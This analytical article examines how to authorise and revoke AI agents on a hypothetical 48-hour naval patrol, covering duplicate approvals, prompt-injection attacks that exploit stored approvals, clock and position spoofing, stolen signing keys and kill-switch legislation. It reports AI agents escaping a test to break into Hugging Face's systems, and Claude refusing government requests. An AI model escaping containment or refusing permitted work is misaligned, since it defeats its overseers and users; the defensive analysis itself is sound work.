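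The researchers measured how often agents repeat a request by testing three families of language models on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 per cent. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous result and 24 per cent after a handover or restart. Agents would repeat requests much less often in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately gave every run an uncertain outcome. The system that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for every repeated request.

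On a contested link, though, an enemy can create the uncertainty. An attacker might be able to cause a second boarding just by blocking the vessel's report of the first, without a key or a recording. Lost acknowledgements produced the most repeats in the experiment.

Xu and colleagues prevent duplicates by keeping a lasting record of each approval, which includes the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new permission. Before the agent acts, the system marks the record as in progress and attaches an identifier that stays the same through every retry. A receiver that has already carried out a request with that identifier returns the earlier result without repeating the action. This design produced no duplicates for any of the 282 actions, or in 12,000 tests in which the researchers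 killed and restarted the software at different points. A second version, which kept the whole record on a server, did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record and does not depend on the form of the token.

The guarantee has conditions that would be hard to meet at sea. Nobody may erase the record or restore an earlier copy of it, and the receiver must recognise a repeated identifier. Duplicates returned when the researchers used a receiver that did not. The system must also recognise the same action when it is described in different words. In a test that included 324 pairs of equivalent requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share the system missed from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. On the patrol, the receiver is a vessel, which would have to keep its own list of completed boardings. "Board the tanker" and "inspect the ship at the northern buoy" might refer to the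 same ship, and a program might not be able to tell.

### Approvals that outlive the order

Many agents store a user's approvals so they do not have to ask again. A stored approval can remain valid after the task that justified it has ended, and an attacker can then exploit it without resending any message. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) calls this *residual authority replay*.

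The researchers used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests. They ran each case with no stored approvals, and again with approvals stored from up to 64 harmless tasks, in which a user had approved actions for good reasons. With no stored approvals, no attack succeeded, because the agent had to ask before taking the harmful step. After 64 tasks, attacks succeeded in 35.1 per cent of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9 per cent with GPT-4.1. They almost never succeeded with Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action.

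As approvals accumulated, the rate at which the models attempted harmful actions stayed about the same. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8 per cent of cases at the start and 40.8 per cent after 64 tasks, but the share of its attempts that went ahead without a new approval rose from zero to 99.5 per cent. The weakness was in the permission system around the model, so it would remain, though less visibly, with a better-behaved model.

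The researchers then varied how much each stored approval covered. The table gives the four models that the attacks affected most.

| What a stored approval covers | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 27.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same type of action within a limited scope | 8.8% | 11.6% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The same action on exactly the same resource | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
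| The current task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Narrower approvals helped a lot, but only those tied to the current task stopped the attacks completely. An approval for one exact file or command can still do harm if something around it has changed. Zhang and colleagues tested such changes in 55 cases with three coding agents in real use: Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. Stored approvals raised the attackers' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for Goose, whose approvals cover a whole tool, and small for Codex, which matches commands more closely.

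Suppose that at hour 10 of the patrol, the commander approved launching boarding boats, and the controller stored the approval. At hour 20, order 13 arrives and the planner accepts it. If the approval is still stored, a forged report could lead the planner to propose a launch, and the controller would allow it. To prevent this, the controller can label each approval with the number of the order under which the commander gave it, and delete the approval when a new objective replaces that order.

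The drawback is that approvals no longer carry over, so the commander must resend them on a link that the enemy may be jamming. This is a minor problem for "observe only", since observation needs few approvals, but a bigger one for routine reconfirmations. If each reconfirmation has a new number and cancels every approval, the commander must renew all the approvals every six hours. A reconfirmation could instead list the approvals that it preserves, which would require fewer messages and make the commander look at the list before signing.

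### Confirming that an order is no longer in effect

When the planner acknowledges order 13, the commander knows that the planner has a new objective. But under order 12, the planner may have told a vessel a minute earlier to stop a cargo ship, or asked a helicopter to meet it in an hour. Those instructions may still take effect.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) studies this problem in software. An agent that runs for a long time leaves behind queued jobs, scheduled tasks and permissions that it has passed to other agents. Zhu and Wang argue that none of the usual signs of a successful stop proves that all of this work has stopped. An agent can acknowledge a cancellation while a job waits in a queue. Revoking a token does not revoke the permissions derived from it, and ending a program on one computer does not stop the work it has sent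 elsewhere.

The procedure has three main steps. The system first retires the old authority at its source so that no new permissions can be based on it. It then places a *fence* at every point where an action could take effect, to reject any request that relies on the retired authority. Finally, it accounts for every action accepted before the fence was in place and every message still in transit. The result is one of three verdicts: the old authority can cause nothing more, something is known to be outstanding, or the answer is indeterminate.

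In the tests, the stop order arrived when a program was about to produce an effect. With cancellation alone, the effect still went through in both cases, and it also went through when the system had only retired the authority at its source. When the system had also placed a fence, the effect failed in both cases. All 17 test cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checker rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. The tests confirm that the software follows the design, but none involved an outside company's service, so they don't show whether real services could support it.

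Zhu and Wang prove that the third verdict is unavoidable in some cases. A remote service that cannot list its pending work and has no fence may have nothing left to do, or it may have one delayed task that will still go ahead. An outside observer receives the same information in both cases, so no method can always tell them apart. Zhu and Wang insist that a system must not treat silence or a timeout as success.

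The controller on each patrol vessel can act as the fence by rejecting any command the planner gave under an order numbered below 13. A vessel within radio range can confirm that it has done so. If vessel 4 is out of contact at hour 20, its state is indeterminate, and the commander should not tell the other side that inspections have stopped. Order 12 expires at hour 24, so vessel 4 should stop inspecting ships then even if it is still out of contact. But Zhu and Wang accept an expiry as evidence only if the system has an authenticated source of time and known limits on clock error and delay. If its clock is wrong, vessel 4 may still be stopping ships after hour 24.

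### Slow clocks and fast clocks

A receiver checks whether an order has expired by comparing the time in the order with its own clock, so an attacker who cannot change the signed order may be able to change the clock instead.

Suppose the commander signs an order at time *s* and it lasts for *T*, so it should end at *s* + *T*. The agent allows a safety margin *e* and stops when its clock reads *s* + *T* − *e*. If the clock is behind by *D*, the agent actually stops at *s* + *T* − *e* + *D*, which is *D* − *e* after the order should have ended. With a margin of 30 seconds and a clock two hours behind, the agent keeps its authority for 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds too long.

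The overrun does not depend on *T*, so a shorter expiry does not reduce it. A ten-minute order on the same clock would run for more than two hours. The effects of a freeze and a slow clock also add up. If an attacker withholds order 13 at hour 20 and has set the clocks back by two hours, the vessels keep inspecting ships for 5 hours, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, almost until hour 26.

The 30-second margin is meant to cover accidental clock error. Over 48 hours, it is enough for a clock that loses up to 15 seconds a day, much more than most quartz clocks lose. Covering a deliberate two-hour delay would take a two-hour margin, a third of the six hours each order lasts.

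A clock that is ahead by *A* causes the opposite fault, making the agent stop *A* + *e* too early. If *A* exceeds the lifetime of an order, every new order looks expired on arrival. An attacker who pushed the vessels' clocks forward by six hours would make "stop and inspect" lapse at once. The controllers would then reject each reconfirmation from the commander, which has much the same effect as jamming even though the messages arrive.

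Vehicle manufacturers have to deal with both errors. Uptane, a system for secure software updates in vehicles, requires each control unit in a vehicle to have a secure way to know the time, because an attacker could otherwise trick the unit into accepting expired files. A unit without its own trusted clock needs a recent time as soon as it powers on, to prevent a freeze attack. *[FOTA] Tech key point*, a guide to vehicle updates that draws on this advice, says that a clock too far ahead makes valid files look expired, while one too far behind lets an attacker freeze or replay old ones.

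*Time as an attack surface*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that a subtle change of time can undermine cryptographic guarantees or bypass authentication without setting off an obvious alarm. It adds that cheap clock components are vulnerable to their surroundings and to physical tampering. On a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others, the software that manages the hardware also controls the time. A planner on a rented server ashore could therefore get its time from a program that the navy does not run.

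Some computers have wrong clocks even when no one has attacked them. The Update Framework lists as an open question whether it needs a mode for users who know their clock is wrong. Such a mode would be convenient, but a computer that ignored its clock could not detect an expired file and would lose its protection against a long freeze.

### Keeping time without trusting the clock

The planner can avoid much of the problem by measuring elapsed time instead of checking the date and time. A simple internal timer counts seconds from when it starts, and nobody can set it over the network. Suppose the planner starts its timer when it sends headquarters a nonce, and the commander signs a reconfirmation that includes the nonce and lasts for *T*. The commander could not have signed before the nonce existed, so if the planner stops *T* after it *sent* the nonce, its authority ends no later than the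 commander intended. This holds even if clocks show the wrong date, and however long the attacker delays the reply.

This method slightly shortens the usable time of every order, because the time between the nonce and the signature counts against *T*. If the commander takes ten minutes to sign a six-hour reconfirmation, the planner can use only 5 hours and 50 minutes of it. The planner also has to transmit, which may reveal a vessel's location. If the timer loses power, the planner cannot determine how long the timer was off, so it must treat the order as lapsed until a new reconfirmation arrives.

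If the vessels must receive in silence, they need a clock they can check. A time server can sign the time it sends, but an attacker can delay or replay that message just like an order. A vessel that can occasionally transmit can include a nonce in its request and measure how long the answer takes. It cannot measure the outward and return journeys separately, so it usually assumes that each took half the total. The resulting error is half the difference between the two actual journey times. An attacker who delays only the reply by 60 seconds puts the clock about 30 seconds behind.

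If the server sends the correct time, the error cannot exceed half the round trip, (*a* + *b*)/2. A vessel with a 30-second margin can therefore reject any answer that takes longer than 60 seconds. To set the clock back by two hours, an attacker would have to hold the reply for about four hours, and the vessel would discard it. The attacker can still block every answer, but the vessel then uses its internal timer, which should stay accurate to within seconds for the rest of the patrol.

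Satellite time needs a different check, because the vessel only receives broadcasts and has no round trip to measure. Signed satellite signals would stop an attacker from inventing a time, but someone could still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them later. The vessel can compare each satellite reading with its internal timer and limit the correction it will accept. With a limit of half a second per hour, a false signal could move the clock by at most 24 seconds in 48 hours, which is within the 30-second margin. The vessel would immediately reject a sudden jump of two hours. The limit must be wide enough to allow for the timer's own error, and the clock must be right when the patrol begins.

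A simpler rule is never to let the clock go backwards. According to *[FOTA] Tech key point*, control units in Uptane reject any time earlier than one they have already received under the same key. This stops an attacker from replaying an old time message, but not from withholding new ones. Like a version number, the time can also be set too high. If the server signs a time six hours ahead, whether by mistake or after a break-in, the unit then rejects the correct time. Because the rule applies to each key separately, replacing the server's key should clear the error, as it does for an inflated version number.

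### False positions

An order can be limited by place as well as time, as the US directive on autonomous weapons already requires of an engagement. A false position can defeat the place limit just as a false clock can defeat an expiry. If a vessel keeps a margin *m* inside the edge of its area, and an attacker shifts its apparent position by *P*, the vessel can cross the edge by up to *P* − *m*. With a margin of one nautical mile and a shift of five, it could stop ships four miles outside the area. A shift the other way would make a vessel well inside the area appear to have left, so it would stop inspecting, and a smuggler could use this to avoid inspection without altering any order.

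A satellite receiver works out position and time together from the same signals, so one false broadcast can affect both limits. It can also affect every vessel within range at once. Vessels that compare positions by radar will detect an attack on one of them, but not an attack that shifts the whole group by the same amount, because their relative positions still agree.

Position is harder to check than time because a vessel has no internal instrument for position as cheap and accurate as a timer. It can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but an unmeasured current of one knot adds an error of one nautical mile every hour. That error would use up the one-mile margin in an hour, and after six hours the vessel could be six miles from its estimated position. A speed check catches crude attacks, since a vessel moving at 20 knots cannot have travelled ten miles in ten minutes. It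 would miss an attacker who shifts the apparent position slowly.

Near land, the vessel can compare its radar picture with charted features that an attacker cannot move. In open water it may have no such reference. If the patrol must not cross a boundary, such as the limit of another state's waters, the commander can end the patrol area several miles short of it. The patrol then never inspects the strip in between, even when nobody is interfering with its positioning.

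## Stolen signing keys and distrusted key-holders

Checks on an order's signature, number and age protect the patrol only while nobody but the commander can use the signing key. A thief with a copy of the key can sign a new order with the next number and the correct time, and it will pass every check the planner makes. Expiry limits a freeze attack to a few hours, but it doesn't limit an attack with a stolen key, because the thief can also sign reconfirmations and keep renewing a false objective. A navy that uses one key for forty vessels can lose control of all forty in a single theft.

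An attacker may not need a copy of the key. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, treat the power to get any file signed as equivalent to holding the key, since the receiver cannot tell the difference. Their paper presents an early design of The Update Framework and describes two break-ins at Linux distributors in August 2008. At Red Hat, an attacker got the company's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed the key had stayed safe inside custom hardware, but it had no secure way to withdraw users' trust in the files already signed. At Fedora, an attacker broke into the server where staff typed the passphrase for the signing key. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. Anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent users a replacement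 in the same way.

### The Microsoft key that outlived its retirement date

When someone logs in to an email account, an identity system issues a signed *token*, which the mail server accepts as proof of who the person is. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any user without knowing their password. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and got into more than 500 mailboxes at 22 organisations, including those of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. SC Media describes the group as linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to The Stack, the group downloaded 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

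The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion for seven months and published its report in April 2024. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reproduces part of the executive summary, in which the board calls the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

Either of two limits on the key would have protected the government accounts if Microsoft's systems had enforced it. Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed the removal because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening its consumer key systems, according to a passage of the report quoted by Duo. The key was still valid about two years after its planned end. Microsoft had also intended it only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it work for business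 and government accounts too. *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (Help Net Security, 2024) quotes the board as saying that the key and the flaw together opened "essentially any Exchange Online account".

When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Its investigators had recognised the forged tokens because they had not come from Microsoft's identity system, which issues all genuine ones. A navy could similarly log every order headquarters signs and have each vessel report the orders it has accepted. If a vessel reported an order that was missing from the log, headquarters would know that someone else was signing. But this detects a theft only after a vessel has accepted a false order, and it requires the vessels to transmit.

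### Separate keys for separate jobs

Samuel and colleagues assume that an attacker will obtain at least one key, so they divide the signing among four roles to limit what an attacker can do with most single keys. The *root* role signs a list of the keys that a computer should trust for each role, including root itself. The *targets* role signs the list of genuine updates. The other two roles sign the timestamp and the snapshot, which the 2010 paper calls the "release" file.

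These files protect each other because they contain *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The timestamp contains the hash of the current snapshot, and the snapshot contains the hash of the current list of updates. A thief with only the targets key can sign a malicious list, but a computer will reject it because its hash is not in the snapshot.

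The table shows what a thief gains from each key, assuming the thief also controls the link. The patrol's commander holds the targets key, which signs objectives, and a server at headquarters holds the timestamp key.

| Keys the thief has | Effect on software updates | Equivalent on the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Can hide new updates until another signed file expires | Can hide the ceasefire order until "stop and inspect" expires |
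| Snapshot | None | None |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Can also combine files that never belonged together | Can also combine the new area with the old objective |
| Targets | None | Can sign a false objective, but the planner rejects it |
| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Can install malicious software | Can give the patrol any objective |
| Root | Can do all of this and replace every other key | Can do all of this and lock out the commander |

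The patrol has this protection only if the server's ten-minute statement includes the hash of the latest order as well as its number. Otherwise, a thief with the commander's key could block the real order 13 and send a false order 13 in its place.

The server must also list an order only after an independent check. If it automatically lists everything that the commander's key has signed, the thief can submit a false order and the second key adds no protection. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that some projects will automate the timestamp and snapshot roles and store their keys less securely, which leaves the targets role with almost full control over what computers install. Having a duty officer telephone the commander before listing an order would restore the protection, but would delay each order by a few minutes.

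The less often someone has to use a key, the more safely an organisation can store it. Keys are generally much safer on computers without a network connection. The root key can stay offline because the file it signs can remain valid for years, whereas the timestamp key has to be on a working server. The commander's key falls between the two. An officer could take it out of a safe for each of the patrol's seven reconfirmations. A one-hour expiry requires 47, and someone will be tempted to leave the key plugged in, so a shorter expiry makes theft more likely. Samuel and colleagues define a key's risk as the probability of its compromise multiplied by the impact, but say neither can be measured well.

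### Two signatures out of three

A thief may still get a well-guarded key, so Samuel and colleagues recommend *threshold signing* for the root and targets roles. An order is then valid only if at least *k* of *n* separate keys have signed it. Split codes for missiles work the same way. The planner needs no special mathematics, because the order can list ordinary signatures for it to check and count.

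Suppose three officers each have a key, and an order needs any two signatures. If each key has a probability *p* = 0.05 of being stolen, independently of the others, the probability that a thief gets at least two is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725.

The first term covers the theft of exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. The result is about a seventh of the 0.05 risk with a single key.

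Enough officers must also be available to sign when an order is due, and the same arithmetic gives the chance that too few will be. The table compares several rules, first with each officer unreachable 5 per cent of the time and then with 30 per cent, as might happen under attack.

| Signatures needed | Thief can sign | Too few officers (5% unreachable) | Too few officers (30% unreachable) |
|---|---|---|---|
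| The only key | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% | 2.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 51% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% | 65.7% |

A two-of-three rule does better than a single officer in every column. But it makes an order harder to issue than a rule that lets any of the three officers sign alone, and the difference grows over a long patrol. If each officer is unreachable 30 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all seven reconfirmations is about 83 per cent when one signature is enough and 18 per cent when two are needed. Samuel and colleagues note that even a 2-of-2 rule gives some protection against theft. It would be a poor choice for the patrol, because one lost key would prevent any further orders.

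The commander can require a different number of signatures for different orders. "Stop and inspect" could need two and "observe only" just one, so that one officer could order the ceasefire even if the other two were unreachable. But a thief with one key could then end the inspections, though not restart them. The two officers whose keys were not stolen could sign an order to resume, but the thief could cancel that too until headquarters made the vessels reject the stolen key.

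### Why thefts happen together

The figure of 0.00725 depends on the three thefts being independent, which they rarely are in practice. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys to manage will probably store several of them together, and those keys then offer no more security than one. They recommend separate computers and different passwords. A shared technical fault can also expose the keys. If one program generated all three and its output is predictable, an attacker who discovers this can work out all of them. The paper therefore recommends using different types of key and different software to generate them.

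Even a small risk shared by all three keys greatly weakens the threshold. Suppose each key still has a 5 per cent chance of theft, but one percentage point comes from a single event that exposes all three, such as theft by a corrupt technician who services every officer's equipment. The chance that a thief gets at least two keys then rises from 0.7 to about 1.5 per cent. If all three keys are on one server and a break-in exposes them all, the chance is the full 5 per cent and the threshold gives no protection.

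An attacker can also defeat the threshold without stealing a key. If all three officers read the order on screens fed by the same computer, someone who controls that computer can show them "observe only" while their equipment signs a different order. Each officer needs a separate device that displays the text it is about to sign. The officers also need to read that text, which may be hard to ensure after several routine reconfirmations.

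### Taking back a stolen key

When headquarters discovers a theft, it must make every vessel stop trusting the key. It can use *explicit revocation*, in which the root role signs a new list of trusted keys without the stolen one. But a thief who controls the link can block the new list, so Samuel and colleagues also use *implicit revocation*, in which trust ends automatically after a set date or number of uses.

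For the patrol, headquarters could create new keys for each operation and use the root keys to approve them only for these vessels and these 48 hours. A thief who obtained enough keys at hour 10 and blocked every later message could command the vessels for at most 38 hours, regardless of how many false reconfirmations the thief signed. A shorter key lifetime would reduce that time, but headquarters would have to deliver new key lists during the patrol, and a jammer who blocked one would cause a lapse. The controllers must also have accurate clocks and enforce the limit, which Microsoft's systems did not do with the 2016 key.

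Replacing keys regularly also protects against a patient thief who collects them one at a time. Suppose each of three keys has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen each year. If nobody replaces them for seven years, about as long as Microsoft kept the same key according to The Stack, a thief has about a 22 per cent chance of getting at least two. With new keys every year, the thief has to steal two in the same year, and the chance over seven years falls to about 5 per cent.

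Nobody can revoke stolen root keys in this way, because the root keys sign the revocations. Samuel and colleagues conclude that replacing them requires some other trusted channel. For the patrol, this probably means sending a technician to each vessel, so the root role needs the strictest threshold and the safest storage.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These protections assume that at least most of the key-holders are on the user's side. In 2026, the US Department of War and Anthropic disputed in court whether the military could trust a supplier that might control its product after delivery.

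The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such uses. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

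The Pentagon told the court in March that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during operations if the company thought the military was crossing its red lines. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the filing. A commander who depends on a planner needs to know before a patrol begins whether someone else can stop it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, later similarly argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system.

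Anthropic replied in a 96-page filing to an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running in classified military networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The company also said that it had no "kill switch", that it could not see how the military used the model, and that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it, according to Axios' report *Anthropic*.

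The evidence on remote control favoured Anthropic. The California court found on 27 August that the company "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access, and that the government had backed away from claiming otherwise. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitoring software cannot intervene. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it accused of growing hostility in the press. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had violated the statute behind that designation.

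In the latest ruling, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation on 25 September by two votes to one, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority relied on a different statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the judges held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

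The majority also pointed to cases where Claude had refused government users' requests, and concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The California court had described one refusal differently, noting that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The parties' accounts of military operations also conflict. The appeals court cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly in February that the company had never objected to particular operations.

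Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse wrote that he expected the court to agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

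Since remote access is no longer in dispute, the remaining concern is what a supplier does before delivery. Even if the supplier of the patrol's planner had no key, the way it trained the planner would affect which ships the planner flags as suspicious and which tasks it refuses. Signature checks cannot detect this, and tests can detect it only in situations the testers think to try. Every supplier has this power, including one that accepts all lawful uses. The Pentagon would reply that a supplier with declared objections is more likely to use it. But a navy can plan around a restriction it knows about, for example by giving the task to another system, which it cannot do with a hidden one.

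### What a static model gives up

If a model's maker cannot reach it, neither the maker nor a thief with the maker's keys can shut it down remotely. The model also stays as it was when delivered. The commander can still change the patrol's objective through the controller, because this does not alter the model. But suppose that at hour 30 the supplier discovers that a certain kind of text on a web page makes the model abandon its task. The supplier could quickly correct a model it hosted itself, but the patrol's copy remains vulnerable until the navy installs a new version.

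The supplier also loses the ability to prevent misuse. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with the model. This counters the concern about a kill switch, but it also means that Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to respect its two restrictions. The maker of a static model also cannot recall it if it malfunctions or someone steals a copy.

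The supplier and the navy could share control of updates. The supplier would sign each new version to show that it was genuine, the navy would test it and add its own signature, and the planner would accept only a version with both signatures. Samuel and colleagues describe this kind of shared responsibility between roles. Neither side could change the model alone, but either could block a repair. The navy's tests would also delay every urgent repair. For a 48-hour patrol, it is probably best to keep the model fixed at sea and update it in port, but an agent that runs for months would need updates while it works.

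### Stop mechanisms required by law

Some legislators want AI developers to keep the kind of control that the Pentagon feared. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a deployed model caused catastrophic harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and those that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At least ten more members had signed on by 5 October, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes.

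A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a powerful system when it malfunctions or escapes human control. *The Law of Stop*, a study by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), offers some support. It surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can halt high-risk systems in a safe state, with a "stop" button or similar means. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

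Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving informational or economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority. The percentages are rough because two language models classified the incidents, but the pattern suggests that a duty to build in a way to stop the system would matter most for agents.

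People who are able to stop a system may still not do so in time. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A switch at OpenAI could have ended the attack sooner only if someone there had noticed it.

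Critics worry about customers losing service when a model is stopped, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on the models. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. If the patrol's planner had relied on one of those models through Anthropic's servers, this unrelated order would have stopped the patrol too.

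Another objection is that an attacker might gain control of the switch. Nvidia makes many of the chips that run AI models, and in an August 2025 post on the company's blog, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against proposals to build kill switches into its hardware. He considered a switch in the chip a flaw that the owner could never remove, unlike optional software that the owner controls, such as the remote-wipe function on a phone. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can disable. The objection applies less strongly to H.R. 9917, because developers can repair a software switch or change its keys. But if one key can shut down every copy of a widely used model, anyone who steals that key can shut them all down.

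A developer can reduce this danger with the same measures that protect the patrol's orders. Separate stop keys for each customer would limit the harm from one theft, and a shutdown of every copy could require signatures from both the company and the Department of Homeland Security. The stop keys should not be able to change the model, so that a thief could interrupt the service but not redirect it. However, requiring two signatures would slow a genuine emergency stop, whose main purpose is to halt the model quickly.

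The White House memorandum rules out company control over shutting down the military's AI. A developer that had to maintain a shutdown capability for all its models could therefore comply only if the military held the stop keys for the copies it uses. On the patrol, the commander could then shut down the planner. If it malfunctioned and the commander failed to notice, or chose to let it continue, neither the supplier nor anyone else outside the navy could stop it.

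## Jamming the link until the objective lapses

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear bombers on the ground, but it knew that a warning might be false. Under its "Fail Safe" procedure, the bombers would take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, then turn back at a set point unless they received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, according to *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret 1958 document that the State Department has since published. The chief of staff expected to approach 100 per cent soon. On 1 March 1958, he ordered the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, to use the procedure to launch its alert force in a defence emergency.

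Because bombers were to return if they heard nothing, a false alarm would not start a war. The chief of staff expected future radars to pick up false targets, and nobody could turn back a missile launched on such a warning. A bomber whose radio broke would also return home instead of continuing to its target.

The same choice left the bombers dependent on one message, the "go" word. An enemy who could block it would turn them back without forging a message or shooting down a bomber. The memorandum does not discuss this, and nothing in it suggests that anyone tried to jam the tests. It claims that launching on a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk", which is too strong, because a crew might accept a false "go" word and the Soviet Union might mistake the launch for an attack.

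A reconfirmation is like the bombers' "go" word, except that the commander has to repeat it, so an agent whose objective expires has the bombers' weakness every time a reconfirmation is due. Any attack that keeps a valid reconfirmation from being sent or received is a *denial of reconfirmation*. An enemy can target the people who sign reconfirmations, but jamming requires only enough noise on the link to block the message.

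### The chance of a lapse

Fail Safe could tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent, since 95 of every 100 bombers would still fly on. The 48-hour patrol has a single planner, and one missed message can end its authority to inspect ships. Suppose the planner needs a confirmation at the start, without which its objective lapses at once, as well as its seven reconfirmations. That makes eight messages. If each gets one attempt, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, the probability of at least one lapse is

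1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34.

Chance alone would therefore interrupt about a third of such patrols. If each message is sent three times and the attempts fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the risk of a lapse over the whole patrol falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Jamming removes this gain because it makes the attempts fail together. If every failure comes from a jammer who keeps transmitting through all three attempts, the risk is 34 per cent again. Even if jamming that blocks all three attempts accounts for only one of the five percentage points, and independent faults for the rest, the risk is about 8 per cent, some 80 times the risk if all failures were independent.

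Attempts over different links are closer to independent. If an enemy jams the radio for the entire patrol but cannot reach the satellite link, three independent attempts by satellite still keep the risk near 0.1 per cent. However, the vessels must then carry and maintain a second system, which the enemy also has a reason to attack.

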